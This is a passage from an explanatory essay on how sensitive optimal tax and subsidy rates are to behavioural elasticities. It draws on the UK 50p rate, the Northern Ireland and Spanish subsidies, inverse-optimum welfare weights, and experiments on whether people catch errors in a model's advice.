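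The difference between 0.35 and 0.46 matters because the government already expected to lose about two thirds of the money. If the loss grows in proportion to e, an elasticity of 0.46 raises it to about £6.4 billion and leaves only £1.1 billion. An elasticity about 30 percent higher would therefore remove almost 60 percent of the promised revenue.

Taxpayers had about a year to prepare for the 50 percent rate. Browne reports in *The 50p income tax rate* that they brought forward between £16 billion and £18 billion of income to pay 40 percent on it instead of 50. Dividends were the easiest income to move, since company owners can decide when to pay them. In the affected group, dividend income rose by 78 percent in the year before the increase and fell by 73 percent in the year after. The OBR estimated that shifting income raised tax bills by £6.1 billion in 2009–10 and lowered them by £7 billion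 over the next three years, a net cost of about £1 billion that the original revenue estimate had left out.

### What the first tax returns showed

In 2012 HMRC, the UK's tax authority, published an analysis of the returns for the first year. To estimate what people would have earned under a 40 percent tax, it looked at how top incomes had moved in earlier years with share prices and with the incomes of people earning between £115,000 and £150,000.

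By this method, top incomes in 2010–11 were about £20 billion lower than they would have been. HMRC judged that £12.3 billion of this income had only moved to the previous year, which left a lasting response of £7.7 billion, or about 8 percent of income. The keep-share had fallen by about 17 percent, so e was 0.48. If HMRC had treated the whole £20 billion as a lasting response, e would have been above 1.

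The BBC's *Budget 2012* (2012) reported HMRC's conclusion that the 50 percent rate was raising about £1 billion at most and could well be losing revenue. In the same Budget, the government announced that it would cut the rate to 45 percent from April 2013. It now assumed an e of 0.45, which the OBR accepted as "reasonable and central". This value implies that a rate of about 48 percent raises the most money. Since 45 and 50 percent lie on either side of that rate, the cut would cost only about £100 million a year.

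The IFS calculated how much the cost of the cut depends on e.

| Assumed elasticity | Effect on annual revenue of cutting the rate from 50% to 45% |
|---|---|
| No response | −£3.5 billion |
| 0.35 | −£700 million |
| 0.45 | −£100 million |
| 0.55 | +£600 million |

A change of 0.1 in e decides whether the tax cut costs money or raises it. But all the amounts except the first are small for a group that paid more than £30 billion a year in income tax. As in the flat-tax examples, being a few points away from the best rate does little harm. (The best rate here is the one that raises the most revenue.)

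The revenue forecast was much more sensitive to e than the rate was. When the assumed e rose from 0.35 to 0.45, the expected yield of the 50 percent rate for 2012–13 fell from £2.7 billion to £0.6 billion. Part of this fall came from a change in method. The OBR based the new figure on the cost of returning to 40 percent, and it noted that estimating the original increase with the same e would have given a higher figure. Even so, the government had spent two years expecting money that mostly wasn't there. The rate was only slightly too high for raising revenue, so an official who looked only at the rate would have had little reason to suspect the forecast behind it.

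### Why more data didn't settle the elasticity

The tax cut made measurement harder again, because people now had a reason to delay income. The OBR first expected these delays to lower 2012–13 receipts by £2.4 billion, then reduced its estimate to £1.7 billion. After another year of tax returns, it found no strong evidence for changing its 2012 judgement, but noted that top earners' incomes could be weak for other reasons, such as troubles in the financial sector.

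In January 2014 leaders of the Labour Party, which wanted to bring the 50 percent rate back, cited official statistics showing that taxpayers subject to it had paid about £10 billion more over three years than projected. The IFS explained that those projections were based on data for 2009–10, before the rate existed. HMRC had estimated e from 2010–11 tax returns, so the extra £10 billion was almost no evidence of whether its estimate was wrong.

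Browne and Phillips (2017), in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, repeated HMRC's analysis with fuller data. In HMRC's early data, incomes in the comparison group (£115,000 to £150,000) rose by 6 percent in 2010–11, but in the complete data they fell by 4 percent. The early figures were too high because more people in this group had filed their returns promptly than in the previous year. With the corrected data and a method much like HMRC's, e fell to 0.31 for the first year but was 0.83 for the second.

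Browne and Phillips doubt that people's underlying response could have grown so quickly. They think HMRC assumed that too much of the income brought forward came from 2010–11 and too little from later years. For example, HMRC assumed that anyone who brought forward a full year's dividends would receive none in 2010–11, but some did. With their own assumptions about timing, e is 0.58 in the first year and 0.95 in the second. The second figure falls to 0.80 if people also delayed as much income from the second year, in anticipation of a tax cut, as they had brought forward from it.

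Other reasonable choices moved the result even further. HMRC assumed in its equation that top incomes would not grow in a year when share prices and the comparison group's incomes were both flat. Removing that assumption, or measuring share prices differently, usually produced an elasticity close to or above 1.

The next table shows the revenue-maximizing tax rates that some of these estimates imply for the highest earners. The rate is 1/(1 + a × e), where a measures how thinly the highest incomes spread out, and Browne and Phillips set a to 1.70. The formula gives the total tax on an extra pound, including National Insurance, the UK's payroll tax. The last column subtracts National Insurance at the rates that applied from 2011, 2 percent for employees and 13.8 percent for employers.

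| Elasticity | Source | Best total rate for revenue | Best income tax rate for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | HMRC's method, fuller data, first year | 65% | 59% |
| 0.35 | Original official assumption | 63% | 56% |
| 0.46 | Brewer, Saez and Shephard | 56% | 48% |
| 0.48 | HMRC in 2012 | 55% | 47% |
| 0.58 | Browne and Phillips, first year | 50% | 42% |
| 0.95 | Browne and Phillips, second year | 38% | 28% |
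| 1.45 | Highest estimate in the same paper | 29% | 17% |

A government that only wanted revenue could use this table to defend almost any income tax rate from 17 to 59 percent. All the estimates except 0.46 and the original assumption come from the same tax change, and their statistical uncertainty is wider than the spread between them. Browne and Phillips's 95 percent confidence interval for e runs from below zero to about 2. They used only twelve annual observations to predict what incomes would have been without the change, so even large differences between their estimates could be due to chance. Browne had already noted that under HMRC's model there was a one-third chance that the best rate was below 30 percent or above 75 percent.

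This result is discouraging for a designer who plans to learn the right rate by trial. The UK changed one rate by ten percentage points and had tax records for nearly everybody affected, yet seven years later researchers still couldn't tell whether the change had raised money. Browne and Phillips note that incomes never reached their expected long-run level, because people were always reacting to the last change or preparing for the next one. A government could reduce this problem by announcing a change at the last moment and promising to keep it, but voters may not want their taxes set that way.

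A designer could also set e as a hidden parameter by choosing among these regressions, and each choice, such as which share index to use, would look like a technical detail.

### Subsidies that paid more than the cost

In November 2012 Northern Ireland began paying businesses for heat from renewable sources. The owner of a medium-sized wood-pellet boiler received 5.9 pence for each kilowatt-hour of heat, guaranteed for 20 years, while the fuel cost about 4.4 pence. The subsidy was linear and had no limit on volume, so owners could make money by burning more pellets whether or not anybody needed the heat.

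The payment exceeded the fuel cost because it also had to cover the price of the boiler. A similar scheme in Great Britain dealt with this by paying a high rate for the first 1,314 hours of use each year and a much lower rate after that. Northern Ireland used a single rate for every hour. This simpler rule was riskier because a rate high enough to encourage people to buy a boiler also encouraged them to waste heat.

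Early uptake was low, which hid the problem. A businesswoman warned the department in charge in 2013 that the scheme rewarded waste, but the government did not introduce a lower second rate until November 2015. Nearly a thousand of the roughly 2,100 applications arrived in the three months around that change, and the scheme closed to new applicants in February 2016. A widely quoted projection put the overspend at almost £500 million over 20 years. The government later prevented much of that overspend by cutting payments to existing owners as well.

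This failure came from a payment higher than the cost of fuel, not from a wrong elasticity. For any E above zero, uptake in the earlier formula, (1 − s)^(−E), grows without limit as the subsidy share s approaches 100 percent. Once the payment exceeds the cost of another unit, only practical limits remain, such as how many hours a boiler can run. An official could have found the error by comparing the payment with the price of pellets. Capping the payment below the fuel cost would have stopped the waste, though it might have attracted fewer buyers.

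Spain made a related mistake with solar power. A decree of May 2007 guaranteed solar producers a fixed price of up to about 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, and the government expected 371 megawatts of capacity by 2010. By the end of 2008, Spain had about 3,400 megawatts, roughly nine times the expected capacity, and the subsidies were soon costing consumers more than €2 billion a year. The government learned of the rush within months, because the rules required it to act once capacity reached 85 percent of the target. But the same rules kept the old price open for at least another year, so investors hurried to finish their projects before it expired.

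In Spain, the effects of the elasticity and the cost are harder to separate. The government underestimated how many investors would respond, but they responded so strongly because the guaranteed price was well above the falling cost of building a solar plant. At 44 cents, almost any project with a grid connection was profitable. If the price had been close to cost, the number of good sites and the cost of borrowing would have held back some projects, and an estimate of investors' responsiveness could have been useful. New rules in September 2008 lowered the price to between 32 and 34 cents and, for the first time, limited how much new capacity could qualify each year. The limit protected the budget even if the new price was also too high.

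## Reviewers and experiments: whether a wrong rate is easier to spot in a simple rule

Anyone could have found the flaw in Northern Ireland's boiler subsidy by comparing the subsidy rate with the price of fuel. Supporters of simple rules say that people outside the process can spot such errors, and they count this as a benefit even if a simple rule doesn't limit the damage from a wrong model. But a flat tax has no fuel price to compare it with, so a reviewer first has to work out which assumptions about behavior the rate is based on.

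### The implied elasticity

The formula for the best flat rate, t/(1 − t) = (1 − ḡ)/e, also works backwards. Solving it for e gives

implied elasticity = (1 − ḡ) × (1 − t)/t

A reviewer can work backward from a proposed rate to the elasticity at which it would be optimal. For an 80 percent tax and a ḡ of 0.6, that elasticity is 0.4 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.1. The reviewer needs the designer's ḡ but not the simulator, and can compare the result with measured elasticities. The range that Saez and colleagues prefer starts at 0.12, so 0.1 looks low.

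It doesn't look very low, though. With a ḡ of 0.5, the same tax would imply an elasticity of 0.125, which is inside that range. To get that ḡ, the designer only has to value an extra dollar at 2.1 for the poorest of the three workers, 0.75 for the middle one and 0.15 for the richest, instead of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and few reviewers could say which set of weights is wrong.

The next table gives the implied elasticity for several taxes and several values of ḡ.

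| Proposed flat tax | ḡ = 0.75 | ḡ = 0.6 | ḡ = 0.3 | ḡ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A reviewer can't infer both the welfare weight ḡ and the elasticity e from a single tax rate. An 80 percent tax is right if ḡ is 0.6 and e is 0.1, but also if ḡ is 0 and e is 0.25. An elasticity of 0.25 is near the middle of the range that Saez and colleagues prefer, and a ḡ of 0 fits someone who cares only about people with no earnings. A designer whose simulator has an e of 0.1 can therefore defend the 80 percent tax as a value judgment, and a reviewer who suspects an error ends up arguing about justice.

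This defense has a limit, because a ḡ below zero would mean that the designer counts taxpayers' losses as a gain. If we rule that out, an 80 percent tax requires an e of 0.25 or less for any ḡ of zero or more, and a 95 percent tax requires about 0.05 or less. A reviewer who is sure that e is above 0.25 can then reject the 80 percent tax without discussing the designer's values.

Moderate errors are harder to catch. Suppose everybody agrees that ḡ is 0.6, and the reviewer accepts any implied elasticity from 0.2 to 1. Every tax between 29 and 67 percent then passes. If the true e is 0.5, the worst of these taxes loses 0.035, about a third of the loss from an 80 percent tax. But if the true e is 1, a 67 percent tax still passes and reduces real welfare to 0.256, from 0.300 with no tax. A stricter reviewer would catch more errors but would also reject some good taxes, because published estimates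 of e vary so widely.

A flat tax can also hide an uneven error that a more detailed rule would reveal. In the earlier example, the simulator wrongly gave the self-employed an elasticity of 0.1 and correctly gave employees 0.5. Separate rates of 80 and 44 percent imply those two elasticities, and a reviewer who knows that self-employed people usually have more room to adjust their reported income would find the 0.1 suspicious. The flat tax of 60 percent does less harm here, but it implies an elasticity of about 0.27, which looks normal.

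The calculation can also produce false alarms. A reviewer who inverted the tuned formula from the AI Economist's trading economy would have found an implausible e of 3 and might have blamed the simulated workers, but e was that high because the formula left out the effects of trade.

### Publishing the values and the elasticity separately

The designer can remove the ambiguity about values by publishing ḡ and the simulated e as separate numbers. If the simulator has no setting for e, the designer can estimate it with a flat-tax sweep like the one by Zheng and colleagues. Economists can then check e against evidence, legislators can argue about ḡ, and the designer can't switch to a different pair of numbers when someone objects. If the published numbers don't produce the proposed rate, the reviewer knows to look for something else in the simulator that changed it.

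The designer should publish ḡ before starting the search. Otherwise the designer can easily choose a ḡ afterwards that makes the result look respectable. Publishing a separate elasticity for each large group would also help, since an average can hide an error about the self-employed. Neither step helps much with moderate errors, because an e of 0.25 looks reasonable even when the true value is 0.5.

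Some AI designers, such as TaxAgent's planner, have no ḡ to publish. A reviewer would have to infer their values from the taxes they choose, as economists have tried to do with real governments.

### Inferring a government's values from its taxes

Economists call this the inverse-optimum method. They take a country's taxes as given, assume that they are optimal, enter an elasticity and solve for the welfare weights. For a flat tax, the calculation is

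ḡ = 1 − e × t/(1 − t)

A 35 percent tax gives a ḡ of 0.95 if e is 0.1, 0.73 if e is 0.5 and 0.46 if e is 1. So a government with almost no interest in redistribution could set the same tax as one with a strong interest in it. An 80 percent tax gives a ḡ of 0.6 if e is 0.1, but −1 if e is 0.5. A ḡ of −1 would mean the government counts each dollar it takes from taxpayers as a dollar of benefit even before spending it, which no official would defend.

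Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, found a mild version of this result in 1995 French survey data on single workers who earned nearly all their income from work. Estimates of how strongly labor supply responds to pay varied so much that they ran the calculation twice, with elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5. When they counted only income taxes and benefits, both elasticities gave positive weights that fell as wages rose, as most economists would expect. When they added health insurance contributions, which work much like a tax, an elasticity of 0.5 gave the richest 5 percent a negative weight.

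The weights turned negative at an elasticity of about 0.35 with the health contributions and about 0.75 without them. Bourguignon and Spadaro conclude that the French authorities either believed people respond little to taxes or attached a negative value to the incomes of the rich. They also show that, under mild conditions, any tax system can look optimal without negative weights if the government assumes a low enough elasticity. So if a designer understates the elasticity, the values behind a high tax will look acceptable to anyone who uses the designer's figure.

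The puzzle is reversed in the United States. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, applied the method to federal taxes from 1979 to 2010. They assumed an e of 0.3 and also tried values from 0.1 to 0.6. With an e of 0.3, the top 1 percent of earners had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, relative to a population average of 1. Standard models assume their weight is close to zero. Actual taxes since the 1986 reform would imply a weight that low only if e were between about 1 and 1.4, far above the usual estimates.

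They describe the result as a trilemma, in which at most two of three statements can be true: the tax system reflects what society values, people believe that e is in the usual range, and society gives little weight to the highest earners. The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez had already noticed the same ambiguity in a single rate. A top rate of 42.5 percent is optimal if e is 0.9 and society gives no weight to extra money for top earners, or if e is 0.25 and that weight is 0.72.

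Lockwood and Weinzierl looked for evidence that would separate the country's values from its beliefs about behavior. The Congressional Budget Office had used elasticities between roughly 0.1 and 0.4 since 1978, which gave no sign that policymakers believed in a high one. In opinion surveys, a large majority of Americans said that high earners should pay more, which suggests that taxes didn't reflect the public's values. But the answers seemed to depend on what information people received first, and Lockwood and Weinzierl found the data insufficient to decide. A reviewer with one proposed rate has far less evidence than years of public records provide, and so has little chance of separating values from beliefs.

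Some conclusions don't depend on the size of the elasticity. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, used every American income tax return from 2012. He showed from tax rates and the shape of the income distribution that the implied weights are generally above 1 for people earning less than about $43,000 and below 1 for people earning more, however strongly people respond to taxes. He needed existing estimates of the elasticity to calculate the weights themselves, which were about 1.15 at the bottom and 0.65 at the top. Similarly, any positive flat tax implies a ḡ below 1 as long as people respond to it, but calculating how much the designer wants to redistribute requires a value for e.

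Researchers can also estimate the elasticities from the same data as the weights instead of assuming them, though the estimates can still be wrong. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) did this for 17 European Union countries and the United States. It studied how the choice between in-work benefits and traditional welfare payments reveals a government's values.

The Netherlands comes close to publishing values and elasticities separately. According to CPB (2012), all major parties have sent detailed tax and benefit plans to the CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, before every national election since 1986. The bureau simulates how people would respond and publishes the results. Because the same bureau evaluates every plan, a party can't make a high tax look better by choosing a simulator that assumes a low e.

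In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) inferred each party's welfare weights from these plans. Every party gave middle incomes more weight than the poor and gave the rich a weight close to zero. The parties also stayed close to the status quo. A government could likewise score all AI designers' proposals in a simulator that none of the designers controls. Differences between the proposals would then be better evidence of the designers' values. But a wrong elasticity in the shared simulator would affect every proposal, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

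### Experiments with apartment prices

All these checks depend on a reviewer who has the relevant number noticing that it is wrong. The best-known experiments on this question are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021). In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model.

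The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four used a model that priced apartments from either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and they could see either how the model calculated its price or only the result. In the two-feature model, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000. All participants saw the same apartments, and the models gave the same rounded prices for nearly all of them, so the groups differed almost only in what they were shown about the model.

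Participants practiced on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then worked through twelve more, the last two of which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model's prices for these two were far too high because it valued bathrooms regardless of whether anybody needed so many.

People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow its good predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. On an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see how the model worked corrected its mistake less than people who couldn't. The number of features seemed to have little effect on whether people caught large mistakes.

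| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the workings make people worse at correcting large mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartments | No clear difference |

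Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the visible calculation gave them too much to look at. In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the model's price before giving their own. Those who understood the model guessed its inflated price fairly accurately and may then have stayed close to that number. A tax official who works through the flat-tax formula with an e of 0.1 could make the same mistake. The official would do the arithmetic correctly, get 80 percent, and may be more comfortable with that answer after working it out personally.

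Both changes that removed the difference are easy to copy. Officials could write down their own estimate of e and the rate they expect before they see the proposal. A warning could appear automatically whenever the implied elasticity falls outside the range of published estimates. In the fourth experiment, the warning improved people's corrections whether or not they could see the model's workings. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments were misleading, while a government would have to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

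### Later experiments

Later studies mostly find that more explanation doesn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, although the tasks they use are very different. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations in Text-to-SQL* (2024), people judged an AI system that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Detailed explanations seemed to persuade them that the system's answers were right even when they weren't. People who received less detail were more cautious.

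*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared nine kinds of AI assistance with none in a labeling task. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments had less than half the odds of labeling an item correctly compared with people who had no help. People who saw only the AI's overall judgment had a smaller drop, which could have been due to chance.

Much the same happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested four ways of displaying AI advice. The richer displays didn't help people tell right advice from wrong. People followed correct advice in 77 percent of cases with the fourth display, up from 68 percent with the first, but they overrode wrong advice in only 35 percent of cases, down from 44 percent.

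*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) provides weak evidence that transparency can help. In the study, 280 people predicted demand for bicycles with a model whose workings only some of them could see. Those who could see them had an average error of 109, compared with 116 for the others. They also did slightly better in all three versions of the task, which differed in how far people could adjust the model's predictions. The overall difference is small enough to be chance, however, and average error doesn't show whether people caught the model's largest mistakes. Still, the result suggests that transparency doesn't always do the harm seen in the apartment experiments.

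A reviewer's own opinions may matter more than the format. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people an AI model's reasoning with deliberate errors. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion trusted it more and noticed fewer of the errors. This is a correlation, so careful readers may just have disagreed more often. But if agreement does reduce scrutiny, officials are least likely to question an elasticity that supports the taxes they already favor, such as an e of 0.1 for those who want high taxes or 2.5 for those who oppose them.

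People in that study had the most trouble noticing omissions. A low elasticity in a simulator often comes from an omission, such as leaving out the ways self-employed people can report less income. A written justification for an 80 percent tax could be correct in every sentence without mentioning tax avoidance.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure of its answer. Participants who saw the model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern. A government could divide a tax review similarly. One person would estimate e from the research without knowing the proposed rate, and another would put that estimate into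 the formula and compare the result with the proposed rate.

### From online participants to tax officials

None of these experiments involved reviewing a tax. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they tested laypeople on one kind of model in one domain, and that experts might behave differently. Their participants received between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of performance. A tax official has weeks to study a single rate, and can ask colleagues and compare it with published elasticities. This makes the official more like the participants who got a warning than those who had to notice the extra bathrooms themselves.

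The researchers' work supports this more hopeful view. They found the misleading apartments by looking at the model's workings and seeing that it put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. Information that distracted participants from predicting prices well helped the researchers find a flaw. A reviewer whose only job is to find what would make an 80 percent tax wrong may therefore benefit from a simple rule, even if the typical participant didn't.

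In other ways the official's task is harder than the participants'. The apartments with too many bathrooms looked odd, and participants had just learned the real prices of ten ordinary apartments. A wrong e affects every simulated taxpayer, so there may be no odd case to notice, and the official may wait years for a result that shows how people really respond. If the proposal is a 62 percent tax based on an e of 0.25, the comparison with published research will reassure the official, even though the tax loses 0.020 when the true e is 0.5.

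Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving tax economists and officials a set of proposals, half of them from simulators with a wrong elasticity, and asking which they would approve. Some reviewers would see flat taxes and others seven-bracket schedules, with or without the implied elasticities. The set should include moderate and extreme errors, since a reviewer who rejects every 80 percent tax might still approve most of the 62 percent ones.

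An error can also persist after someone spots it. Northern Ireland's government did not change its boiler subsidy until about two years after a businesswoman warned it about the waste.
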